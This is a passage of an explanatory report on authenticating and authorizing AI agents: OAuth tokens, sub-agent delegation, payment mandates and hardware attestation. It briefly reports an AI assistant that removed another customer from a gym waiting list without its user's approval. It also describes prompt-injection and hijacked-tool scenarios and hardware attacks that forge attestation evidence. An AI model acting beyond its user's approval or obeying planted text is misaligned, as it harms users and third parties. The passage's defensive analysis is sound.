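That last omission is probably the most serious. Programmers know which databases an ordinary program will need because they wrote the steps, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. An administrator therefore has to guess what access the agent will need. Granting too little will interrupt the agent's work, and granting too much gives up much of the benefit of zero trust.

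Reviewers mostly welcomed the draft. Paul Carleton, who works on a standard for connecting agents to tools, reported at the June meeting that how agents should authenticate came up in every conversation with large companies. Sheffer also supported the work, but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" because it didn't explain when workload identity was enough and when an agent also needed an OAuth token. Sheffer suggested using workload identity alone when an agent makes a request on its own behalf inside one organization.

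Sheffer raised two other objections that the July version did not resolve. One was that the draft covers issuing and renewing credentials but not retiring an agent, whose name investigators may need to look up long afterwards. The other was that the approach suits agents a company builds and runs itself much better than agents it rents from a vendor. Many companies will rent their agents, and they may be unable to inspect those agents or install credentials in them.

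The WIMSE group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues by September 9, 2026, as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, and can still change it. Other proposals start from a similar idea. For example, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) applies the group's work to give agents independent identities.

### Program, instance, model or sub-agent?

Justin Richer, who chaired the June meeting, asked what it means for an agent to look like a workload. The answer depends partly on what the name refers to. With ordinary software, it usually refers to the program. If the shop runs 20 copies of its checkout service, they can all share a name because they do the same job and are interchangeable.

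Running copies of an agent program may have different instructions, memories and principals, so they are often not interchangeable. One might be ordering kettles while another answers complaints. SPIRE's checks may be unable to tell them apart, because both can run from the same file under the same user account. The shop can run each copy under its own account or in its own container, or rely on the platform that runs them to identify each one.

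*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) takes the second approach. The draft is exploratory and doesn't represent the position of Anthropic, where Carleton works. It describes platforms where customers create a new agent for each chat channel or code repository. The employee who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to set up credentials for it at other services. In practice, all of a customer's agents share one credential, so the services can't tell which agent did what.

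Under Carleton's proposal, the platform gives each agent a permanent identifier and never reuses it for another agent. The customer's administrator configures an outside service once to trust the platform's signed statements about that customer's agents. The service then accepts each new agent the first time it appears and uses properties in the signed statement, such as the agent's team or role, to determine what the agent may do. This solves the practical problem, but the service has to rely on the platform to identify agents correctly, because the platform's signature would still be valid if it confused two agents.

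The model is a poor basis for an agent's identity, because thousands of unrelated agents can use the same model and one agent can use several. Kasselman and colleagues treat the model as an outside service that the agent calls. But a new model can change how an agent behaves while the agent's name and permissions stay the same, so it would make sense to log the model's version.

Agents can also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see these sub-agents. If a sub-agent uses its parent's identity, it has all the parent's permissions, and everything it does appears in the logs as the parent's activity. Suppose the stock agent starts a sub-agent to read suppliers' websites. With its own identity, the sub-agent could have permission to read pages but not to place orders, so malicious text on a supplier's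 site could do less damage.

A sensible rule is to give a separate identity to anything the company might want to restrict or switch off separately. If 1,000 agents each started 10 sub-agents a day, following this rule strictly would add 3.65 million identities a year, and investigators might need any of them later.

### What governments recommend

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST proposed a project to test existing identity standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth, on agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds working examples from commercial products. The concept paper consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, and how to limit permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will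 need.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. *Back to the Future* draws on them and concludes that early users of agents are repeating old mistakes. For example, many allow impersonation by sharing their passwords with agents or letting local agents run under their user accounts. The post also warns against relying too much on human approval, because people who get constant requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

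The project has moved slowly. On its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), the NCCoE announces a summary of the comments and says it will release more material on a rolling basis. On November 10, nine months after the concept paper, Galluzzo was still calling it a planned demonstration.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance written by six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and dated May 1 on NCSC New Zealand's page. It recommends that each agent have its own identity and keys, and that organizations keep a registry of approved agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. It also recommends that agents use mutual TLS for every call to another agent or service, and that credentials expire when the job is done.

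Even with these controls, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, and an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can then approve payments through the agent, and the logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its job. Narrower permissions would limit the damage, but stronger authentication would not reveal the attack, because the requests do come from the agent.

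Mutual TLS proves who is at the other end of a connection, but it doesn't put a lasting signature on each message. The agencies therefore go too far in saying that it ensures non-repudiation, meaning that an agent's operator can't later deny what the agent did. If the shop and a supplier disagreed about an order, the supplier would have only its own log as evidence, and the shop could dispute it. A signed order would be much better evidence.

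### Does this work on the open web?

Inside the shop, one administrator can enrol agents, write the policy and read the logs. The administrator can safely block every unregistered program because the shop knows which programs should be there. The shop has no list of expected programs for its public website. Ana's agent has never enrolled with the shop, and the shop can't inspect the machine the agent runs on. No authority has power over both the shop and the agent's operator. If the shop applied the joint guidance to its public website and refused every unregistered agent, it would turn away customers.

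The US publications acknowledge this limit. Rose and colleagues state that the tenets don't directly apply to public pages that need no login, and that a company can apply only some of its policies to registered customers. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their first project.

Some older advice could now backfire. In 2020, Rose and colleagues suggested that a sudden rise in visits to a customer portal from unfamiliar browsers might indicate an automated attack, and that the company could limit those visits. In the autumn of 2026, such a rise could have meant only that customers had started using Muse.

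Carleton's approach extends workload identity beyond a single organization, but it needs an administrator at each customer to set up the trust. That requirement is reasonable for a company that pays for an online service. Ana has no administrator, so the shop would have to make its own arrangements with agent operators. If 1,000 shops each made one with each of 50 operators, there would be 50,000 arrangements. A shared registry would need 1,050 enrolments, one for each shop and operator, but whoever ran it would have the same gatekeeping power that worries critics of Cloudflare's lists.

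Sites can still adopt the zero-trust practice of checking every request against their own rules, whoever sends it. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it couldn't undo the removal. The booking system could have prevented both actions by enforcing the booking window and letting customers change only their own bookings. Knowing the assistant's name wouldn't have prevented either.

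But a site can enforce only the rules it has been given. If the user wanted a Tuesday class for under $20 and the assistant booked a Friday class for $35, the booking would break none of the gym's rules. To refuse it, the gym would need a record of what the user had authorized.

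## How does a person give an agent limited authority?

OAuth, the web's main standard for granting limited access, can provide that record in a form that the software of a site like the gym's can check. Its designers had in mind apps that print someone's photos or read their calendar. Most proposals for agents build on OAuth.

Suppose that at 10:00 Ana gives a hosted agent 30 minutes to buy her one flight to Chicago for at most $400. The agent delegates the search to a sub-agent, which should be able to look up fares but not buy anything.

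### From passwords to tokens

Ana could give the agent her airline password, but *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The agent has to store the password, so anyone who breaks into the agent's systems gets it too. Ana can't limit what the agent does with her account or for how long, so it could also spend her air miles or cancel her other trips. To cut off one agent, she has to change the password, which cuts off every other program that uses it.

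OAuth gives the agent an access token instead. The airline needs a login service that issues tokens (OAuth calls it the authorization server) and a booking system that accepts them. They work together like this:

1. The agent works out which permissions it needs and sends Ana's browser to the airline's login service with a request for them.
2. Ana logs in there, so the agent never sees her password.
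3. The login service shows her a consent screen: the agent wants to search for flights and buy one for up to $400 before 10:30.
4. If she agrees, the login service sends her browser back to the agent with a code that works once.
5. The agent sends the code straight to the login service and proves its own identity, for example with a workload credential.
6. The login service returns an access token, and the agent includes it in its requests to the booking system.

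The code passes through Ana's browser, where other software might copy it. Newer versions of OAuth therefore add a check called PKCE. In step 1 the agent generates a random secret and sends only a hash of it. In step 5 it sends the secret itself, which a thief who copied the code wouldn't know.

### What the airline can check

An access token can be a random string that the booking system looks up, or it can contain the details itself, signed by the login service. Ana's agent might get this one (simplified, with clock times in place of the usual count of seconds):

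```
{
  "iss": "login.airline.example",
  "aud": "booking.airline.example",
  "sub": "ana-4417",
  "client_id": "agent.example",
  "exp": "10:30",
  "scope": "flights:search",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "flight_purchase",
    "max_purchases": 1,
    "max_total": "400.00 USD"
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the agent's key" }
}
```

The first two lines give the issuer and the system the token is for. The token names the principal in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, as Kasselman and colleagues recommend, so the airline can see both.

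The `scope` line is OAuth's original way to describe permissions. A scope is a short label that the site defines, such as "flights:search". Labels work well for simple permissions but badly for purchases. A "flights:buy" scope would let the agent buy any number of flights at any price, and the airline can't define a separate label for every possible budget. A later extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), added `authorization_details`, which lets an agent ask for something as specific as one flight for up to $400. The airline has to decide which details it supports and write software to enforce them.

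| Question | Can the airline tell? |
|---|---|
| Did Ana approve a purchase of up to $400? | Yes, because she did so on the airline's own page |
| Is the price within the limit? | Yes, but it has to count taxes and bag fees |
| Is this the first flight bought with this approval? | Yes, if it keeps a record |
| Did Ana want this flight and not a later one? | No, unless the token also lists acceptable times |
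| Has the agent already bought a flight from another airline? | No |
| Is the agent following Ana, or instructions planted on a web page? | No |

The token doesn't change when the agent uses it, so the booking system has to record purchases separately. If the agent sends two orders at the same moment, the system might find no earlier purchase for either and accept both. To prevent this, the system has to mark the approval as used before it confirms a booking.

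The limit also applies to only one airline. If Ana approves the same request at three airlines so that her agent can take the best fare, the agent could buy three flights for a total of $1,200, and each airline would correctly find that the agent had stayed within the limit there.

### Making a stolen token useless

Ordinary access tokens are called bearer tokens, which Flanagan (2026) compares to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. If Ana's token were a bearer token, someone who copied it from a log at 10:05 could use it for the next 25 minutes.

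The `cnf` line prevents this by tying the token to a key. Under a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449), the agent generates a private and a public key, and the login service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the agent sends the public key and a short note signed with the private key. The note contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a number the agent hasn't used before and a hash of the token. The booking system checks that the public key matches the fingerprint and that the signature is valid, so a thief who has the token but not the private key can't use it.

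DPoP's note doesn't cover the contents of the request, such as the flight number. In September 2026 the IETF's OAuth group discussed an alternative that can also cover the contents, using HTTP Message Signatures, the standard behind Web Bot Auth. Neither method helps if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent will sign whatever the attacker wants.

### Handing the search to a sub-agent

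Token exchange, which the IETF standardized as RFC 8693, lets the agent trade its token for a narrower one to give to the sub-agent. If the agent gave the sub-agent a copy of its own token instead, the sub-agent could buy flights too. With a key-bound token, the agent would also have to share its private key.

At 10:02 the agent sends the login service two tokens. The `subject_token` shows whom the request is for, and the agent uses the token it got from Ana's approval. The `actor_token` identifies the sub-agent. The agent asks for permission to search and nothing else. It also has to prove its own identity, since otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for new ones. The login service returns a token for the sub-agent:

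```
{
  "iss": "login.airline.example",
  "aud": "search.airline.example",
  "sub": "ana-4417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finder.agent.example",
    "act": { "sub": "agent.example" }
  },
  "exp": "10:12",
  "scope": "flights:search",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the sub-agent's key" }
}
```

The `act` entry (short for "actor") identifies the sub-agent, and the entry nested inside it identifies the agent that delegated the task. The `sub` entry is still Ana. If the sub-agent tries to buy a flight, the booking system will reject the request because the token is for the search system and doesn't include permission to buy.

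*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this delegation, because the sub-agent keeps its own identity. The standard also allows a token that names only Ana, which it calls impersonation. Such a token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, but the airline can't tell from it that an agent is involved.

The usual rule for a chain of agents is that authority may only shrink at each hand-over:

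permissions of the new token ⊆ permissions of the old token

expiry of the new token ≤ expiry of the old token

Token exchange allows this but doesn't require it, because the login service decides what to issue. An agent can also ask for too much by accident, because a request for several permissions at several services covers every combination. If it lists "search" and "buy" as permissions and the airline and a partner hotel as services, it is asking for four permissions, including one to buy a hotel room, which Ana never mentioned.

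The rule alone doesn't enforce a budget. If the agent gave two sub-agents permission to spend $400 each, neither token would be broader than the original, but together they would allow $800. The agent has to split the $400 between them, or the airline has to count all spending against Ana's original approval.

Suppose the sub-agent finds a flight for $372, and the agent orders it at 10:09. The airline's booking system now has to tell its payment system to charge Ana's card. If it passed along the agent's token, someone who found a copy in an internal log might be able to reuse it with a different amount. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging it for a transaction token, which works only for one transaction with fixed details. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes that these tokens name the agent and the principal too:

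```
{
  "sub": "ana-4417",
  "act": { "sub": "agent.example" },
  "txn": "booking-8812",
  "tctx": { "amount": "372.00 USD" },
  "exp": "10:10"
}
```

### Cancelling and asking again

Suppose instead that Ana changes her mind at 10:05 and cancels the permission on the airline's website. If the booking system checks each token with the login service, the agent loses access at once. If it only checks the signature and the expiry time, which is faster, the agent's token works until 10:30.

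Cancelling the agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the sub-agent's, either. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so the sub-agent might be able to keep searching until 10:12. That does little harm here, but it would matter more if the sub-agent could spend money. The login service could also signal to the airline's other systems that Ana has cancelled. Kasselman and colleagues would require any system that receives such a signal to stop accepting the affected tokens.

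A 30-minute access token expires too soon if Ana wants her agent to watch fares for a month. Her consent has to last all month, even though each access token is brief. For longer jobs like this, the login service can also issue a refresh token, which the agent sends only to the login service to get new access tokens. If Ana has cancelled the agent's access, the login service refuses to issue more. Shorter-lived access tokens make cancellation take effect sooner but need more renewals. An agent that worked around the clock for 30 days would need 1,440 access tokens if each lasted 30 minutes, and 8,640 if each lasted five.

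The airline can ask Ana again before a consequential step. Using the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) protocol, the login service could message her phone at 10:08 to ask whether to buy the 7:15 a.m. flight for $372. This fills a gap in the token, because Ana sees the actual flight and can say that 7:15 is too early.

It also matters who asks Ana for approval. An agent can show its own "Shall I buy this?" button, but the airline can't verify that Ana pressed it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that a confirmation inside the agent's own interface isn't authorization until the login service has turned it into a grant. By that standard, when a user approves a request from OpenAI's dots inside ChatGPT, OpenAI learns what the user wants, but the approval doesn't authorize anything at the airline.

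Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) object in *AI Identity* that asking a person through CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents. They are right about routine steps. If the agent checked 200 fares and Ana took ten seconds to approve each check, she would spend 33 minutes on approvals. But she needs to approve only the purchase, so the objection is much weaker for errands like this than for an agent that makes hundreds of consequential decisions a day.

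### The main proposals

Most of the proposals for agents use the same few parts. They differ mainly in who states the limit and who can check it.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, say a site should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. They would extend OAuth and the login standard OpenID Connect with a signed credential that describes the agent, its user and its permissions. Unlike an ordinary token, it could also describe what the agent is unable to do. In one example, a doctor's agent can read only text, and a medical portal gives it a patient's file that includes a video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. With information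 about the agent's limitation, the portal could have requested a human review.

They also propose turning plain-language instructions into access rules that people can audit, a step that Kasselman and colleagues leave out. A language model might well turn "get me to Chicago cheaply" into a sensible budget, but someone still has to check the result.

The OpenID Foundation's paper of October 2025, which Tobin South also led, is a set of recommendations, not a new protocol. It concludes that current OAuth works well when one organization controls the systems involved and the user is present. It finds gaps when an agent works across organizations, runs alone for long periods, or serves several people. For example, if an agent in a team's chat channel takes instructions from both a manager and an intern, it is unclear whose permissions it should have. South found no popular protocol that supports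 shared agents.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect agents to outside tools, in November 2024. An airline could run an MCP server that offers agents one tool for searching and another for buying. The first version had no authentication, but the protocol has since adopted OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth that requires PKCE. A server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass them on to other services. How it should log in to those services is less settled, and South found that developers often wrote their own solutions.

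MCP also has to handle connections between agents and servers with no prior relationship. An earlier method let any program register automatically, which South criticizes for creating many anonymous clients. In a newer method, the agent's operator publishes a description at a web address, and that address serves as the agent's name. But Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that OAuth 2.1 handles delegation and scopes as its predecessor did. An airline that adopts MCP would still have to build the $400 limit itself.

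Payment companies have the customer authorize a purchase rather than access to an account. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are signed records of what a customer authorized. If Ana is present for the purchase, the airline draws up a cart with the exact flight and price, and she signs it. If she won't be present, she signs her conditions in advance, such as the $400 limit and the deadline, and the agent buys a ticket when it finds a flight that meets them. The card network and the bank receive a separate mandate showing that an agent was involved.

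The airline issues an OAuth token, which is useful mainly to the airline. A mandate carries Ana's own signature, and her bank can use it as evidence if she disputes the charge. Mandates could also solve the problem of the three airlines if all three charge through one payment provider and that provider keeps count. But a mandate doesn't give the agent access to Ana's airline account, so the agent may need a token as well.

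Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, mainly helps a shop distinguish agents that Visa has approved from ordinary bots, rather than learn Ana's budget. The agent signs its requests to the shop, as in Web Bot Auth, and can state whether it is browsing or buying. It can also include payment information and details that help the shop recognize the customer.

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, told the IETF's OAuth group in June 2026 that OAuth lacks the right foundation for what agents need (*Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). His alternative is called AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White have a different proposal with the same name, which extends OAuth instead of replacing it (Flanagan, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, 2026).

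| Proposal | How it limits the agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | A signed credential describes the agent, its user and its permissions | Research proposal from January 2025 |
| OpenID Foundation paper | Existing OAuth tokens, with the agent named separately from the user | Recommendations from October 2025 |
| MCP authorization | OAuth scopes that each server defines | In wide use |
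| AP2 | The customer signs a cart, or conditions for a later purchase | Public specification since September 2025 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Identifies the agent and customer; the budget is set elsewhere | Public specification since October 2025 |
| AIMS | OAuth tokens combined with workload identity | Adopted by the IETF's WIMSE group by September 2026 |
| AAuth (Hardt) | A new protocol | Three deployments by June 2026; now feeding into OpenID Foundation work |
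| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | An extension of OAuth | Individual proposal to the IETF |

Judging by Pieter Kasselman's comment at the June meeting, so many proposals probably coexist because some people want to fix existing OAuth systems within months, while others are designing replacements for infrastructure that could take nearly a decade to change.

### When the limits don't hold

This assumes that the airline offers an interface for agents. If it has only a website, Ana's agent has to log in as she would, and the airline never receives the $400 limit. The agent's operator can enforce the limit in its own software, but the airline can't check that it did. Ana could partly protect herself with a virtual card number capped at $400, because her bank would refuse any larger charge. The cap wouldn't stop the agent from cancelling her other trips.

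Companies often don't use the available tools, even for their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

Consent screens work only if people read them. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues observed people installing Android apps and found that only 17% paid attention to the permissions they were granting. South expects agents to produce thousands of requests per user. A request to book one flight for up to $400 is at least easier to judge than a request for "access to your account".

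Precise permissions again require a person to predict what an agent will need. If the only seat left costs $395 and a bag costs another $20, the total is $15 over Ana's $400 limit. She would probably pay the extra $15, but the agent has to stop and ask. If she had approved $500 to avoid such interruptions, the agent could have wasted $100. Ibrahim and Li propose limiting which resources an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. They also propose checking conditions at each request, such as whether an employee's agent is inside the company network. Their design adds these rules to the permissions an organization already has, so it suits a company better than it suits Ana, who has no such system for her errands.

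Delegation gets harder when the sub-agent belongs to another company. So far, the airline's own login service has issued every token, so the airline can trust them. Suppose the agent hires an outside fare-finding service, which hires another. The airline may then receive a request from a company it has never dealt with, based on authority that a third company passed on. The IETF's draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (August 2026) notes that the two organizations usually have no prior agreement covering the request. Often only the issuer's own policy keeps a later agent from getting more authority than an earlier one, and the airline can't verify from the token that it did.

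The nested `act` entries don't solve this, because Jones and colleagues specify that a site must base its decision only on the current actor and treat earlier ones as informational. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard also has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain as it grows. They propose six variants, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether a site can verify it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that different kinds of token have no consistent way to record who is acting for whom, and proposes one.

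At the June meeting, George Fletcher counted 32 drafts about agents and delegation in six months, seven of them on how delegation should work. He thought that naming a user and an actor was no longer enough, but several attendees wanted the group to agree on the problem before choosing a solution.

### Tracing who authorized what

Suppose Ana asked for a Friday flight and gets a Saturday one for $372. The token, which has a $400 limit, helps a little in working out who is responsible. The airline stayed within the limit, so the mistake probably lies with Ana, the agent or the sub-agent. If the airline had accepted a $450 booking, the mistake would clearly have been the airline's.

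It is harder to find out which. The agent's operator has Ana's instruction, the sub-agent's operator has the search results, and the airline has the token and the booking. These records may use different formats and different names for the same job. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argues that existing logs and authorization systems each record part of what happened, with no common way to connect a user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions and the resulting action. Kühlewind proposes a shared record format and a piece of context that travels with each request, perhaps in a web header or inside the token.

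The IETF declined Kühlewind's first request for a session in July 2026, but scheduled one for its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda lists it as a "birds of a feather" session, where the IETF discusses whether to take up a subject, not as a meeting of an established group. The agenda barred presentations of specific solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of what a group should cover. The speakers' examples included an ordinary user's agent and a company's agent that sets up cloud services.

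A common standard is therefore still a long way off. Its designers would also have to decide how much of Ana's instruction to include in the record. The operator's full copy would be the best evidence that she asked for Friday, but if that copy were sent with every request, the airline and the fare-finding service could read why she was going to Chicago.

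## Can attestation prove what an agent is running?

A token records what Ana allowed, but it doesn't show which software is using it. Suppose Ana sends a hosted agent to collect her test results from a clinic's website. The operator promises that the agent runs a well-tested model and that the operator's staff can't read the data passing through it. A signed request would confirm which operator made these promises, but not whether they are true. Model developers often publish a "model card" describing how a model was trained and how it performed in tests, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card doesn't guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

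Remote attestation could give the clinic better evidence of what the agent is running. The machine that runs the agent measures its own software and signs the measurements with a key protected by its hardware, and an outside party checks them.

### How a machine reports on itself

The IETF's *RFC 9334*, published in January 2023, gives standard names to the parties:

| Role | What it does | In Ana's case |
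|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed measurements, called evidence | The server running her agent |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The maker of the server's processor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The developer of the agent's software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values | A checking service that the clinic trusts |
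| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verifier's result | The clinic |

A measurement is usually a hash of a piece of software. As the server starts up, each program measures the next one before running it. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and so on up to the agent. A tampered program can't falsify its own measurement, because the program before it has already taken it. Nothing measures the code that runs first, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for that code.

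The check then goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. The server's hardware signs the measurements and the nonce together:

   evidence = Sign(hardware key, measurements and nonce)

3. The verifier checks the signature, makes sure the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
4. The verifier signs a result, and the clinic decides under its own rules whether to release Ana's test results.

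Without the nonce, the operator could save evidence on Monday, install different software on Tuesday, and keep sending Monday's evidence. A timestamp would also prevent this, but many secure processors lack a trusted clock. But the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. In June, a server can still sign measurements taken when it started in January, and its software could change just after it signs.

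The evidence also has to come from the machine that runs the agent. Otherwise the operator could pass the clinic's checks with one server running the claimed software and run Ana's agent on another. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that the evidence must be tied to the endpoint that receives the data. One way is to include a hash of the connection's public key in what the hardware signs.

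In RFC 9334's background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the clinic, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to every site it visits. The passport model probably suits agents better, because thousands of sites could read results in a common format without understanding each chip maker's evidence. The standards are still incomplete. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists a general token format that the IETF standardized in 2025, but the formats for verifiers' results were still drafts in May 2026.

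### What there is to measure in an agent

An agent is more than one program, and a match means something different for each part. In this table, the weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and the system instructions are the standing orders the operator gives it before any user speaks to it.

| Part | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor is genuine and has the required security updates | Who can physically reach it |
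| Program | The code around the model is the expected version | Whether that code has a flaw |
| Model weights | The model is the expected one | How it will respond to new text |
| System instructions | The operator hasn't changed the standing orders | What a user or a web page tells the agent |
| Tool settings | The agent has the expected list of tools | What the tools do when it calls them |

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read or alter any program, and could also falsify the measurements. SPIRE's process checks don't protect against this. That is reasonable when a company checks its own servers, but the clinic doesn't control the operator's servers.

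A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, removes the need to trust the operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other software, including the cloud provider's, from reading it. Some enclaves protect only selected parts of a program, so developers have to split it up. Confidential virtual machines protect a whole operating system and everything running on it, so existing software is easier to move into them.

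Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the main processor's encryption doesn't cover GPU memory. Some newer GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have a confidential mode that protects their memory too. The GPU attests itself to the virtual machine, and the two then encrypt everything they send each other.

### What researchers have built

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, the most complete system, which is built on AMD processors and an NVIDIA H100. Omega measures nearly everything in the table, along with the user's request and the agent's answer. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while each request and answer added about 0.2. Attestation would therefore delay the first request by almost 26 seconds, but Omega can reuse most of the measurements for later requests.

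On web tasks with a small open model, each of the agent's turns took 36% longer in Omega than in ordinary software containers and 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines, not counting the time to calculate measurements. A person waiting for test results could tolerate that delay. However, Bodea and colleagues tested the prototype without the inner barrier that separates agents from Omega's own software, and without the trusted start-up sequence that anchors its measurements. They estimated that the barrier would add almost no delay. They also checked the attestation protocol with an automated prover, but the proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works. The design doesn't defend against physical attacks or side channels, such as timing differences that leak information.

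Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, addressed the narrower problem that an agent's developer may advertise a guardrail, a filter that blocks unsafe or false answers, without running it. They put an open-source guardrail in an Amazon enclave and loaded the developer's private agent behind it. With each answer, the enclave can produce a signed document containing a measurement of the guardrail's code and a hash of the question and answer. Checking the document takes 5 milliseconds. In simulated attacks, the check detected every altered guardrail, document and answer.

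The enclave made the agent about 34% slower and raised its hourly cost from about 1 cent to 19 cents, mostly because it needed a larger machine. Running the agent continuously for 30 days would cost $138 instead of $7.50. An operator might accept that cost for handling medical records, but it is far too high for comparing kettles.

Jin and colleagues' enclave also contained no model weights. The agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the content-safety guardrail called Llama Guard 3 the same way. The attestation therefore covers the code that called these services, but not the models themselves. Any agent whose model is hosted by another company has the same gap, unless that company attests its servers too. An attested guardrail can also still miss unsafe content. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to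 advertise the system as proof of safety.

### What the same agent does with different text

Even if an attestation covered every component, it wouldn't prove how the agent will behave. In an example of prompt injection from Bodea and colleagues, a shopping agent reads planted text saying that guitars must always be bought in pairs. The agent has the same code, weights and instructions whether it buys one guitar or two. Omega's hash of the input could help an investigator confirm later which text the agent received, but it wouldn't show whether that text was malicious. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can give different answers to the same input.

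A measurement also doesn't show whether a model is safe. It is a hash, which is useful only if someone has tested the model and published the matching hash. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of enclaves for agents, similarly notes that evidence is useful only to the extent that the recipient can interpret it.

Attestation can show that an earlier test applies to the model in use. Suppose a tester finds that one in every 1,000 attempts to trick a model makes it leak private data. If the operator attests that it runs this model, a clinic has good reason to use the tester's figure. Attestation doesn't make the model safer, though, so 50,000 such attempts would still cause about 50 leaks.

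Personal agents are harder to cover because they change with use. Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent's prompts, memory and learned skills can change while its identity and credentials stay the same. Evidence from an earlier evaluation may still be genuine but no longer apply. Measuring the memory wouldn't help much, because once the agent remembers what Ana told it this morning, its memory has a different hash from yesterday's, and nobody could have published a reference value for it in advance.

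*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to get around this with AEGIS, a system that attests an agent's actions as well as its code. It checks whether those actions satisfy limits derived from the agent's authorized job. This is closer to what a site's operator wants to know, but somebody still has to turn the job into limits. AEGIS is designed for scientific computing clusters, whose administrators know what jobs they have approved, while the clinic knows much less about Ana's errand.

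### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation depends on the secrecy of the hardware's signing key. In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on enclaves, and the last of them, TEE.fail, worked against current Intel and AMD processors. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that the attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, although the attacker needs access to the server and control of its operating system. SC Media reported that TEE.fail could also undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs and expose attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker could sign false evidence that a verifier would accept.

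The manufacturers mostly replied that they had never promised their products would resist such physical attacks. In its 2025 statement on *TEE.fail*, Intel said these attacks remained out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. But CyberInsider reported that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA had all acknowledged the findings and were considering mitigations. Schneier objected that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against.

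Schneier's objection is the stronger one when an agent's operator owns its servers. The clinic wants attestation to avoid relying on the operator's word, but this operator can open the machine. To do that, an operator that rents its servers from a cloud company would need help from someone inside that company. Jin and colleagues' system depends on this separation, since Amazon runs the hardware and an Amazon service signs the evidence. The clinic then has to trust Amazon, which may well be easier than trusting a small operator it has never heard of.

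Some later attacks didn't need physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) reports that a malicious cloud company could infer private data from a confidential virtual machine by watching how it uses shared parts of the processor. Intel says careful programming inside the virtual machine can prevent this. The attack threatens the secrecy of Ana's test results more than the accuracy of the attestation measurements.

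### Google's plan to attest browsers

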